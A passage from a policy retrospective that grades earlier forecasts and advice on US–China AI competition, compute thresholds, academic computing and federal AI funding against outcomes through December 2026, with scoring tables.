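| Central access limits misuse (Brundage and colleagues) | Prediction | Partly borne out | Partly borne out |
| Publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases (Shevlane and Dafoe) | Prediction | Untested | Untested |
| People use models like GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam (OpenAI) | Prediction | Partly borne out | Partly borne out |
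| Weigh the benefits of openness against later risks (Bostrom) | Uptake | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |
| Explore risk assessment before publication (Brundage and colleagues) | Uptake | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |
| Release powerful language models in steps (OpenAI) | Uptake | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |
| Governments monitor AI's spread and abilities (OpenAI) | Uptake | Adopted | Adopted |
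| Decide by the rule the whole field should follow (Shevlane and Dafoe) | Uptake | Not adopted | Not adopted |
| Report consequences and computing power in papers (Partnership on AI) | Uptake | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |

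## Judge China's strength in AI (2018 to 2021)

The advice on chips, software and publication all depended on how strong the writers thought China was. Matheny expected the democracies to keep their lead in AI, while other writers expected China to overtake the United States within the decade. Both views took shape after July 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan for AI. Under the plan, China aimed to match the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some fields by 2025, and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

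According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition. Most Americans who assessed China thought of AI the same way, so they counted things that mattered less once general-purpose models arrived.

### Ding's index

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) tried to quantify China's strength in AI. He divided AI capability into four drivers: hardware, data, research and commercial activity. For each driver, he averaged one or more measures of a country's share of the world total. He then averaged the four results, weighting them equally.

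| Driver | Measures (China's share, then the US share, in percent) | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip production, 2015 (4, 50); funding for makers of FPGAs, chips that users can reconfigure (7.6, 42.4) | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 (20, 5.5) | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI specialists (13.1, 26.2); presentations at a leading AI conference, 2015 (20.5, 48.4) | 16.8 | 37.3 |
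| Commercial activity | AI companies, 2017 (23, 42); investment in them, 2012–16 (6.6, 43.4); start-up funding, 2017 (48, 38) | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four drivers | 17 | 33 |

China's score is the average of 5.8, 20, 16.8 and 25.9, or about 17. The American score is the average of 46.2, 5.5, 37.3 and 41.1, or about 33. Ding concluded that China had roughly half America's capability.

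He also used the index to test a claim by Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, that data mattered enough to outweigh China's weaknesses. Without data, the Chinese driver scores add up to 48.5 and the American ones to 124.6, a gap of 76.1. China leads by 14.5 on data, so data would have to count about 5.2 times as much as each other driver (76.1 ÷ 14.5) for the two countries to draw level. Ding wrote "over four times", which slightly understates his result.

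The index would still score China behind the United States, at about 19.5 to 32, if it used only the later of its two investment figures. Those figures look like a weak spot because China's share is 6.6 percent in the earlier one and 48 percent in the later one.

Adding the drivers together is a bigger problem. A country with all the world's data and no chips would score 25, although it could not train a model. Ding dealt with this better in his text than in his formula. He called chips a possible bottleneck and pointed out that four of the ten leading American chipmakers specialised in GPUs, the best chips for training, while none of the ten leading Chinese ones did.

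### The overtaking argument

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's business in China, made the opposite case in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He argued that researchers had already made the big discovery, deep learning, and that the next stage would be applying it. That stage would depend above all on data, and Lee wrote that if data was the new oil, "China is the new Saudi Arabia". It would also take many competent engineers, aggressive entrepreneurs and a helpful government, all of which he thought China had.

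Two years later Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, by then chair of the NSCAI, turned this into a warning in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020). They reported that Chinese consumers spent $50 through their phones for every dollar Americans spent that way, and that each payment left a record an AI system could learn from. Chinese universities produced three times as many computer science graduates as American ones, and Chinese start-ups received half the world's venture capital for AI in 2018.

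Allison and Schmidt forecast that, on the current trajectory, the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years, but China would then catch up and "pass us quickly thereafter". They qualified this forecast by saying that China had the advantage if progress came mainly from applying known methods, while the United States had it if progress came from new breakthroughs. Their essay appeared about two months after OpenAI released GPT-3 but does not mention the model.

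Allison, Klyman and colleagues (2021), in *The Great Tech Rivalry*, extended the comparison to other technologies, with Schmidt among the outside reviewers.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model and measures how long Chinese developers take to match American scores. Every model that led the field between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. For example, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, close to the 144.9 that OpenAI's o4-mini had scored seven and a half months earlier, in April.

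The gap may have shrunk since. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so China as a whole was probably no further behind than that.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) judged that the gap had "effectively closed". It used the Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 trailed the top American model by 5 points, and in March 2026 the best Chinese model trailed by 39 points. The report gives these gaps as 0.4 and 2.7 percent, but the percentages mean little because the scale has no natural zero. Arena points work like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons.

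The two measures are compatible. Most questions people ask a chatbot do not need the strongest model, so voters may barely notice a gap of several months. Stanford's report also cites research suggesting that some companies tune their models to the Arena.

The Next Web (2026) compared the Arena figure with a 2023 gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on standard tests. The two numbers come from different scales, so the comparison makes the change look more precise than it is.

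China also gained on the United States in counts of "notable" models, which Epoch AI's staff select by hand. Fudan University's summary of the Stanford reports gives 61 American and 15 Chinese models for 2023, and 40 and 15 for 2024. Stanford HAI counted 50 and 30 for 2025.

| Measure | Who leads | Size of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, combined test scores, 2023–25 | United States | About seven months |
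| Best model, Arena votes, March 2026 | United States | Preferred in about 56 of 100 comparisons |
| Notable models, 2025 | United States | 50 to 30 |
| Data centres | United States | More than ten times as many as any other country |
| Published AI research and its citations | China | Not a single figure |
| Most-cited 100 AI papers, 2024 | China has 41 | Up from 33 in 2021 |
| Best open-weight models, 2026 | China | Not a single figure |

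In November 2024, Schmidt told a Harvard forum moderated by Allison that the United States was falling behind China in developing powerful AI, according to The Harvard Crimson (2024). American companies were ahead on the most powerful models, which he was talking about, though his claim was defensible on research and citation measures.

Another measure of strength is how widely a country uses AI. Ding argues in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that analysts pay too much attention to inventions, and that China is weak at spreading a technology through its whole economy. Lee, by contrast, thought applying AI was China's strength. The evidence is mixed. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports high local adoption of language models. Stanford HAI puts China first in installing industrial robots, but most of these have little to do with recent AI.

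### Five premises

The forecasts rested on five claims that events can test:

- More data decides the race (Lee, Allison and Schmidt).
- Computing power is China's weak point (Ding).
- The Chinese state will hardly regulate AI (Allison and Schmidt).
- Chinese firms will follow and not set the pace (Ding).
- Chinese AI researchers will move to the United States and stay (Toner).

#### Data

The view that data would decide who used AI best was common in 2020. Ryseff (2020) wrote in *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* that data had replaced elite researchers and faster computers as the deciding factor.

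In a brief on military AI, CSET argued that comparing how much raw data two countries produce is too crude a way to judge which has the advantage. An AI system needs data about its own task, which somebody has to store, clean and label, and a country that does this first for a particular use has an advantage in that use. CSET also saw little chance of transferring commercial data to the battlefield. For instance, records of what shoppers buy will not teach a system to pick out a submarine on sonar. CSET noted that newer methods might need less real-world data.

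CSET was right about the premise, though the reason turned out to be simpler. Language models learn mostly from text on the public internet, which an American company can collect as easily as a Chinese one, regardless of the size of either country's population. The quality of the data also matters. Stanford's report describes a model that did about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, largely because its makers had chosen their data carefully.

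Data about people did help with the AI applications of 2018. Chinese firms, which the state had given access to its photographs of citizens, led in facial recognition, but that was only one branch of AI.

Ding partly made the same mistake, because a quarter of his index was the number of phone users, which he used to measure data. Without that quarter, China's score drops to about 16 and America's rises to about 42, which would put China at two-fifths of America's capability instead of half.

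#### Computing power

Allison and Schmidt wrote that in AI "brain power matters more than computing power". Ding's emphasis on chips has held up better. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. MERICS also lists limited access to advanced chips as a Chinese weakness. Chip controls made that weakness worse, but Ding identified it four years before the main controls began.

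A shortage of computing power did not leave Chinese models far behind, however. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train R1 and that xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶, nearly ninety times as many, to train Grok 3, counting only the final training runs. Both models came out in early 2025, and Epoch AI gave them almost equal scores, 139.3 for R1 and 138.7 for Grok 3. Allison and Schmidt deserve some credit, since skilled engineers can make up for a good deal of missing hardware.

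#### Regulation

Allison and Schmidt described China's laws, government and public attitudes as "green lights" for AI. That was already doubtful when they wrote. The State Council's 2017 plan promised the first AI laws and ethical norms by 2025, and Ding had reported in 2018 that one analyst considered a new Chinese privacy standard more demanding than the European Union's rules. He thought the common belief that China protects privacy poorly might soon be out of date.

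China then regulated AI earlier than almost anyone. The Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, and other agencies issued three sets of rules in under two years:

1. Rules on recommendation algorithms, issued in December 2021, made companies register algorithms that could sway public opinion and let users turn off personalised recommendations.
2. Rules on synthetic media, issued in November 2022, made providers label realistic fakes and check their users' identities.
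3. Rules on generative AI, issued in July 2023, made companies assess the security of public chatbots and register them. The answers have to reflect "core socialist values", and the companies are responsible for using lawful training data.

All three were in force a year before the EU's AI Act. American Affairs describes the two countries as almost opposites: the United States has many legal barriers to building infrastructure but hesitates to regulate models, while China regulates algorithms and subsidises infrastructure.

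The premise was false, but this did not slow China as much as Allison and Schmidt's reasoning would suggest. The final rules on generative AI exempted research and systems that companies don't offer to the public, and Chinese companies released their strongest models after the rules took effect. The rules mainly protect the state's control over information.

#### Followers and leaders

Ding reported that Chinese researchers could quickly reproduce any advanced algorithm but produced less fundamental research. In 2019 he told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that 66 percent of the world's open-source AI software had its main developers in the United States and only 13 percent had them in China.

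That was still a fair description at the end of 2024, when Chinese companies were catching up with methods that others had mostly invented. It fits less well now. Stanford's report credits DeepSeek with a training method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them against fixed rules, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the better ones. This removes the need for people to label answers or a second model to judge them.

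Chinese companies also lead in open-weight models. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) called it by far the largest open-weight model. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. Moonshot chose which tests to publish, so this result probably overstates how well Kimi K3 compares.

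Most of the companies that did this were not the ones the state had chosen. Allison and Schmidt listed five national champions: Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime. In Stanford HAI's list of the 20 organisations with the most notable models in 2025, Alibaba has 11 models, Baidu has 1, and the other three do not appear. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, has 4, and Moonshot has 3.

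Ding had warned that state money might do less than it seemed to, noting that none of the 911 government investment funds he counted had yet produced a successful sale. State backing still matters. Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, contrasts American private investment with Chinese state planning. The Next Web's figure that American private investment is 23 times China's exaggerates the difference in total spending because it leaves out state money.

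#### Researchers

Toner told the same commission that about half of the American AI workforce was foreign-born. She estimated that 85 to 90 percent of Chinese computer science students in the United States would stay if they could, and that most did. Allison and Schmidt wrote that four in five Chinese students abroad went home. Both could be right, but Toner's estimate is the better guide to AI because Allison and Schmidt's figure covers students of every subject in every country.

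She added that a worse American immigration climate could end this advantage. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers of all nationalities moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the latest year alone. The United States is still home to more AI researchers than any other country, so the premise still holds for those who had already come.

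### What each picture recommended

Ding told the commission that leaving policy roughly as it was would be defensible, since the American lead was structural and industrial policy often backfires. He recommended helping start-ups turn research into products, paying more attention to AI accidents, and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until 1995. Toner wanted better visas for AI researchers, more money for basic research, and narrow, clearly explained restrictions. Ding, Toner and Zwetsloot had argued together in 2018 that AI was not a zero-sum contest.

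Allison and Schmidt called for a national effort to recognise the challenge, recruit the best people from around the world, build on the popularity of American software, and cooperate with China where neither country could protect itself alone. In 2021, the commission that Schmidt chaired called for an "AI-ready" United States by 2025.

Both sides wanted more foreign talent and some cooperation. They differed mainly on urgency and on what a Chinese gain meant for the United States. Neither recommended restricting chips, the policy that became most important. The case for it fits Ding's view that hardware is a bottleneck much better than Lee's view that data matters most. But Schmidt's commission endorsed controls on chipmaking equipment, while Ding advised against making supremacy over China the goal.

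### Scores

By December 2026, sixteen months after Allison and Schmidt's five-year forecast period ended, China had not passed the United States in the strongest models. Their caveat about breakthroughs held up better than their forecast. They had ranked brain power above computing power, so by their own reasoning a shortage of chips should not have preserved the American lead. This weakens the possible defense that the chip controls changed the trajectory.

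Congress did not revive the Office of Technology Assessment. Ding's method of judging each driver separately had some influence on officials, who singled out computing power, but politicians still speak of a single race. The advice against zero-sum thinking barely qualifies as "partly adopted". Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, but the Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race".

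President Biden ordered easier visas for AI specialists in October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and that September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the main skilled-worker visa. The Pentagon set up a central AI office in 2022 and Congress paid for chip factories, which both count toward being "AI-ready", but the phrase is too vague for a firmer grade.

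| Claim or advice | Part | End of 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data decides the race (Lee, Allison and Schmidt) | Premise | Failed | Failed |
| Computing power is China's weak point (Ding) | Premise | Held | Held |
| The Chinese state hardly regulates AI (Allison and Schmidt) | Premise | Failed | Failed |
| Chinese firms follow and do not set the pace (Ding) | Premise | Held | Partly held |
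| Chinese AI researchers move to the United States and stay (Toner) | Premise | Partly held | Partly held |
| China does not overtake the United States (Ding) | Prediction | Borne out | Borne out |
| The United States keeps a narrow lead until 2025 (Allison and Schmidt) | Prediction | Untested | Borne out |
| China then passes it quickly (Allison and Schmidt) | Prediction | Untested | Contradicted |
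| Judge China's ability by its drivers (Ding) | Uptake | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |
| Revive the Office of Technology Assessment (Ding) | Uptake | Not adopted | Not adopted |
| Do not treat AI as a zero-sum contest (Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding) | Uptake | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |
| Make it easier for AI researchers to immigrate (Toner) | Uptake | Partly adopted | Reversed |
| Make the United States "AI-ready" by 2025 (the commission) | Uptake | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |

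## Fund and measure computing power (2020 and 2021)

If hardware limits what a country can do with AI, as Ding argued about China, a government can act on its own supply of compute as well as a rival's. In April 2020 Brundage and colleagues asked developers to measure the compute they used and governments to buy more for academics, so that outsiders could check what AI companies said. In March 2021 the NSCAI asked Congress to spend large sums on research, chips and shared computing, mainly to keep the United States ahead of China.

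### Claims that outsiders can check

By 2020 many AI companies had published ethics principles. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage and colleagues argued that these did little to earn trust, because outsiders couldn't tell whether a company followed them. Airline passengers, by comparison, rely on inspectors, standards and laws rather than the manufacturer's advertising.

Developers should therefore make "verifiable claims", meaning statements that could be false and that people can test against evidence. For example, "We trained this model with 3 × 10²³ calculations" is verifiable because someone with the company's records could show if it was wrong, but "We take safety seriously" is not. Brundage and colleagues admitted that narrow claims are easier to verify than broad ones, but that the public cares most about the broad ones.

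They proposed ten mechanisms in three groups:

- **Institutions:** outside audits, red-team exercises, payments to people who find bias or safety flaws, and sharing information about AI incidents.
- **Software:** records that let investigators trace what a system did, research into how models reach their answers, and ways to train on private data without exposing it.
- **Hardware:** security features in AI chips, precise measurement of compute, and compute for academics.

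Red-teaming spread fastest. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that insiders and outsiders would test their models before release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test major new models. These promises were voluntary, and the companies decided how much of the results to publish.

#### Security features in chips

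A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor that protects data and programs even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine. iPhones use one to store the owner's face data. A chip can also sign a statement about the software it is running, and a remote customer can check that statement. A hospital could then send patient records to an AI company and get proof that the company's staff can't read them. A developer could guarantee that its model never leaves a particular chip.

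In 2020, ordinary processors had enclaves, but the specialised chips that developers increasingly used for AI did not. The slowdown from using an enclave looked tolerable. In one test on an ordinary processor, each pass through the training data took 12.9 minutes inside an enclave and 12.3 minutes outside, although accuracy fell from 92.4 to 90.8 percent. Brundage and colleagues asked industry and academia to develop security features for AI chips.

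Nvidia built such features into the H100 and made them generally available in 2024. Customers mostly use them to keep their data private from the cloud company whose machines they rent, and rarely to prove anything about safety. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that they could forge the signed statements by attaching equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so it may not worry a cloud customer much. But it is a serious weakness when outsiders want to check the claims of an AI developer that runs its own data centre, because the developer has that access.

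#### Measuring compute

Researchers in 2020 often published how much compute they had used, but they had no standard way to count it. Chips can calculate with 8-bit, 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, so one calculation may take far more work than another. Counting is also harder when developers use several kinds of chip in a project or start from a model somebody else trained.

Better accounting of computing power would help auditors. If a laboratory owns enough chips for ten projects and reports only six, an auditor can ask what the other chips were used for. As a modest first step, Brundage and colleagues asked at least one laboratory to account for a single project in great detail and report whether others could do the same.

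BigScience, an open research collaboration, came close to following the recommendation in 2022, when its researchers estimated the energy use of their language model BLOOM, including the experiments before the final training run. In 2024, Meta published the total for its largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. Most other leading laboratories kept their totals private, but by then governments had started to require these figures by law.

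### How a compute threshold works

A government that wants to supervise only the most powerful models can use training compute to identify them. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The government can't rely on a list of dangerous abilities alone, because nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained and tested.

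Neither the 2020 list nor the commission's report proposed a threshold. Markus Anderljung, Shahar Avin and Brundage, who had all worked on the 2020 list, co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, which in July 2023 suggested 10²⁶ calculations as an example threshold. President Biden's executive order used the same number that October. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and how the models did in red-team tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

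A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying four numbers: the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's top speed, and the share of that speed the chips reach. Suppose a developer has 25,000 H100s, each capable of 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40 percent of that speed.

- Calculations per second: 25,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁸
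- Calculations per day: 9.9 × 10¹⁸ × 86,400 ≈ 8.5 × 10²³
- Calculations in 90 days: 8.5 × 10²³ × 90 ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁵

This run would pass the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ on its twelfth day but end before reaching the American threshold, which would take 117 days. It uses 54 million chip-hours, which would cost $108 million at $2 an hour, so a threshold at this level exempts small companies and most universities.

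The counting problems of 2020 affect these laws too. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit calculations a second as 16-bit ones, and neither the order nor the EU Act specifies which kind counts. A developer that switches to 8-bit numbers could double its official total without using more chips or time. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers choose how to estimate their total if they expect the result to be accurate within 30 percent.

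President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was signed, which ended the kind of federal monitoring that Clark still favoured. States then took up the idea. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 but signed a narrower law in September 2025. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law that December, the same month Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

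### Why thresholds have weakened

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a model that needed 10²⁶ calculations in October 2023 would need only about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, below even the European threshold. Epoch AI scored DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok 3 almost equally, but R1 falls below both thresholds and Grok 3 is above both.

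A threshold can also catch too many models. Lawmakers meant the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations for exceptional models, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above it.

Another problem is that a model's training total leaves out the compute used to run it. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasons at length before it answers. A model that writes 50,000 words of reasoning instead of a 1,000-word reply uses roughly fifty times as much compute on that question. A user can also run many copies of a model at once and keep the best answer. Two customers with the same model can therefore get very different abilities from it, depending on how much they spend.

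Brundage and colleagues assumed in a 2020 footnote that training a model took more compute than running it, but they noted that running models was beginning to need serious resources too. That was a reasonable description at the time, and they used it only to argue that academics needed more compute.

The strongest argument for keeping thresholds is that they are easy to apply and are used only to decide who gets a closer look. The most capable models still come from companies that spend heavily on compute. Lawmakers have also added other tests. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and California puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue test remains useful as training gets cheaper, but it misses a small company that builds a very capable model.

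### Compute for academics

Brundage and colleagues and the commission both wanted public money for academic computing, but for different reasons. Brundage and colleagues wanted academics, who have no financial stake in the results, to test commercial models, build open alternatives and check companies' claims about compute. The commission worried about a "compute divide" separating large companies and elite universities from other universities. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the detailed plan behind that chapter of its report, predicted that the divide would damage university research and training and hold back small businesses.

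The commission recommended a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to give researchers computing time, data and technical help. It asked for $30 million a year at first, plus contributions from companies. Congress had already set up a task force to plan the resource, and in January 2023 the task force proposed a much larger version that would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in January 2024 with companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. It was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), but is now becoming permanent. In September 2026 NSF announced a centre to run it and said the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) put the centre's funding at $35 million over five years. That money pays for coordination, a website, training and support,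 while companies and government agencies provide much of the computing.

NSF reported that the cloud company Voltage Park would give the pilot one million hours on H100 chips, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3's final training run. If the roughly 900 teams that Bruch reports the pilot has reached split those hours equally, each would get about 1,100, or less than six days on a server with eight chips. Other partners gave computing too, and many useful projects need far less than a large language model does. But the total is not enough for academics to reproduce what the leading companies do.

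The commission's figure of $30 million a year would not have changed that. At $2 per chip-hour, it buys 15 million chip-hours, enough to run about 1,700 H100s continuously. That would have been generous in 2021, when few universities had comparable computing power, but by 2024 the largest companies were building clusters of 100,000 chips.

In 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and California passed a law that set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute.

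The case for public computing rested partly on the assumption that companies published most of their research. Brundage and colleagues wrote that a shortage of compute was therefore often what stopped others from building open alternatives, and that government support might be needed to keep open-source AI thriving. The leading American companies no longer publish their methods, but academics can download strong open-weight models and study them with modest equipment. They still can't check how a closed model was made, though secrecy is a bigger obstacle to that than compute.

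The commission's prediction has partly come true. Stanford HAI found that companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier. But universities still produce much of the most cited research, and small businesses can rent the best models for a few dollars, which the commission did not foresee.

### The commission's spending targets

The commission wanted Congress to double federal spending on non-defence AI research every year, from about $1 billion in 2020 to $32 billion in 2026. According to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a think tank that Schmidt founded after the commission closed, $32 billion is about what the government spends on biomedical research.

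The official figures come from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the annual report from the programme that coordinates federal computing research. They combine civilian and military work, so the table leaves out the Pentagon's share.

| Fiscal year | Commission's path | Federal non-defence AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.1 billion |
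| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (estimate) |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.2 billion (President's request) |

The 2026 figure is only the President's request. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, Congress gave five main research agencies more than he requested. But if AI research kept its 2025 budget, its funding would have reached about a tenth of the target.

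Spending roughly tripled from the commission's baseline, although some of the rise may come from how agencies label their work. In an earlier series of NITRD figures, nearly two-fifths of the 2023 total came from programmes whose main subject was not AI. Defence spending also fell short. The American Institute of Physics reported at the time that the commission wanted $8 billion a year for military AI research by 2025. The NITRD supplement puts the Pentagon's share at about $0.9 billion that year, and the Pentagon's own broader count of its AI budget request was $1.8 billion.

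The commission also proposed a National Technology Foundation that would turn research into usable technology, with a budget growing to $20 billion a year. Congress instead wrote a new NSF directorate with a similar purpose into the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and authorised $20 billion for it over five years. An authorisation only permits spending, and a later budget law has to provide the money. SCSP found that many science agencies had received less than the Act authorised.

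The commission wanted 30 more AI research institutes at universities, at a cost of $200 million a year for three years. NSF had 27 by the end of 2024, up from seven in 2020. The government spent $118.5 million on them in 2023 and budgeted $69 million for 2024.

#### Did the missing money matter?

The commission argued that the United States needed substantial new federal investment to remain the world's leader in AI. The federal government didn't make that investment, and American companies still made the strongest models in December 2026. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* puts private American investment in AI at over $109 billion in 2024, more than thirty times the federal research budget.

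CSIS replies that companies mostly pay for work that will soon become a product, while governments pay for early ideas that anyone can use later. SCSP's example is reinforcement learning, which NSF funded in the 1980s and developers now use to train chatbots. If this is right, the harm from underspending in the 2020s may not appear until the 2040s. This argument is plausible, but it is not the one that made the 2026 deadline sound urgent.

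### Chips made in America

NSCAI's *The Final Report* set the goal of staying at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in chips and reviving American chip manufacturing. The CHIPS and Science Act provided $52.7 billion for the chip industry, including $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research, plus a 25 percent tax credit. Congress had already authorised such a programme in January 2021, two months before the final report, so the commission supported the idea but did not originate it.

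The money had visible results. TSMC, which received a grant of up to $6.6 billion, was making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona around the end of 2024, and Intel began producing its most advanced chips there in 2025. The research part has gone less well, and Rebuilding.tech's *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center* reports that the government dismissed two-thirds of the staff who oversaw it.

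The lead is more than two generations by process name, but less than two by transistor density. TSMC's newest process in December 2026 is 2 nanometres, three steps (5, 3 and 2) ahead of SMIC's improved 7-nanometre process. Khan's report defines a new generation as a doubling of transistor density, and TSMC's process fits between two and three times as many transistors into the same area, which is between one and two doublings. TSMC is Taiwanese and makes its newest chips in Taiwan, so the lead belongs to America's suppliers more than to America. The equipment controls, which the commission also supported, probably did more to preserve the lead than the CHIPS Act, since SMIC still has no EUV machines.

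### Who counted the recommendations

The best-known count of the commission's adopted recommendations comes from the commission itself. ExecutiveGov (2021) reported the commission's statement that the defence act for fiscal year 2021 included more than 19 of its recommendations. The commission's former spokesperson, Tara Rigler, gave the figure as 19 in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). The act became law in January 2021, so the count covers the commission's earlier reports and doesn't measure uptake of the final one.

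The Batch also reports, citing *Wired*, that the recommendations had entered more than 190 laws in 2021. This can't be right, because Congress passed fewer than 100 laws that year. The number may refer to bills or separate provisions.

After the final report, the commissioners planned to spend six months helping the White House, Congress and the Pentagon carry it out, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. The commission closed in October 2021. Congress had required yearly progress reports from the Solarium Commission but not from this one. SCSP has followed the research budget since, but its chief executive, Yll Bajraktari, was the commission's executive director, so this too is largely people assessing their own advice.

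### Scores

The recommendations scored "partly adopted" here progressed by very different amounts. Federal AI research reached a tenth of its target, while NSF created more than half of the extra institutes. The research resource's score changes to "adopted" in 2026 because the government made it permanent, although it remains small. The commission's warning about losing the lead had no deadline, so it remains untested, but each year that the United States leads without the recommended funding counts against it.

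| Claim or advice | Part | End of 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders lack the compute to check companies' claims (Brundage and colleagues) | Premise | Partly held | Partly held |
| A compute divide damages university research and small firms (the commission) | Prediction | Partly borne out | Partly borne out |
| Without much more federal research money, the United States loses its lead (the commission) | Prediction | Untested | Untested |
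| Run red-team exercises and share the methods (Brundage and colleagues) | Uptake | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |
| Build security features into AI chips (Brundage and colleagues) | Uptake | Adopted | Adopted |
| Measure one project's compute in great detail (Brundage and colleagues) | Uptake | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |
| Fund far more compute for academics (Brundage and colleagues) | Uptake | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |
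| Set up a national research resource (the commission) | Uptake | Partly adopted | Adopted |
| Raise non-defence AI research to $32 billion by 2026 (the commission) | Uptake | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |
| Create a $20 billion technology foundation (the commission) | Uptake | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |
| Add 30 AI research institutes (the commission) | Uptake | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |
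| Revive American chip manufacturing (the commission) | Uptake | Adopted | Adopted |
| Stay two generations ahead in chips (the commission) | Uptake | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |

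## Which kinds of reasoning held up

The seven cases have 79 grades in total: 17 for premises, 30 for predictions and 32 for uptake. The table below shows one number where the count was the same at the end of 2024 and in December 2026, and two numbers separated by an arrow where it differed.

| Grade | Equipment | Chips | Software | Misuse | Openness | China | Compute | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
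| Premise held | 2 → 1 | 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 | 1 → 0 | 2 → 1 | 0 | 7 → 3 |
| Premise partly held | 1 → 2 | 1 | 2 → 3 | 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 1 | 6 → 10 |
| Premise failed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Prediction borne out | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 → 2 | 1 | 1 → 2 | 0 | 6 → 9 |
| Prediction partly borne out | 0 | 1 → 2 | 0 | 2 → 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Prediction contradicted | 0 → 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 | 1 → 3 |
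| Prediction untested | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 2 | 2 → 1 | 2 | 2 → 0 | 1 | 16 → 11 |
| Advice adopted | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 → 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 → 3 | 8 → 10 |
| Advice partly adopted | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 → 2 | 4 | 4 → 3 | 8 → 7 | 22 → 19 |
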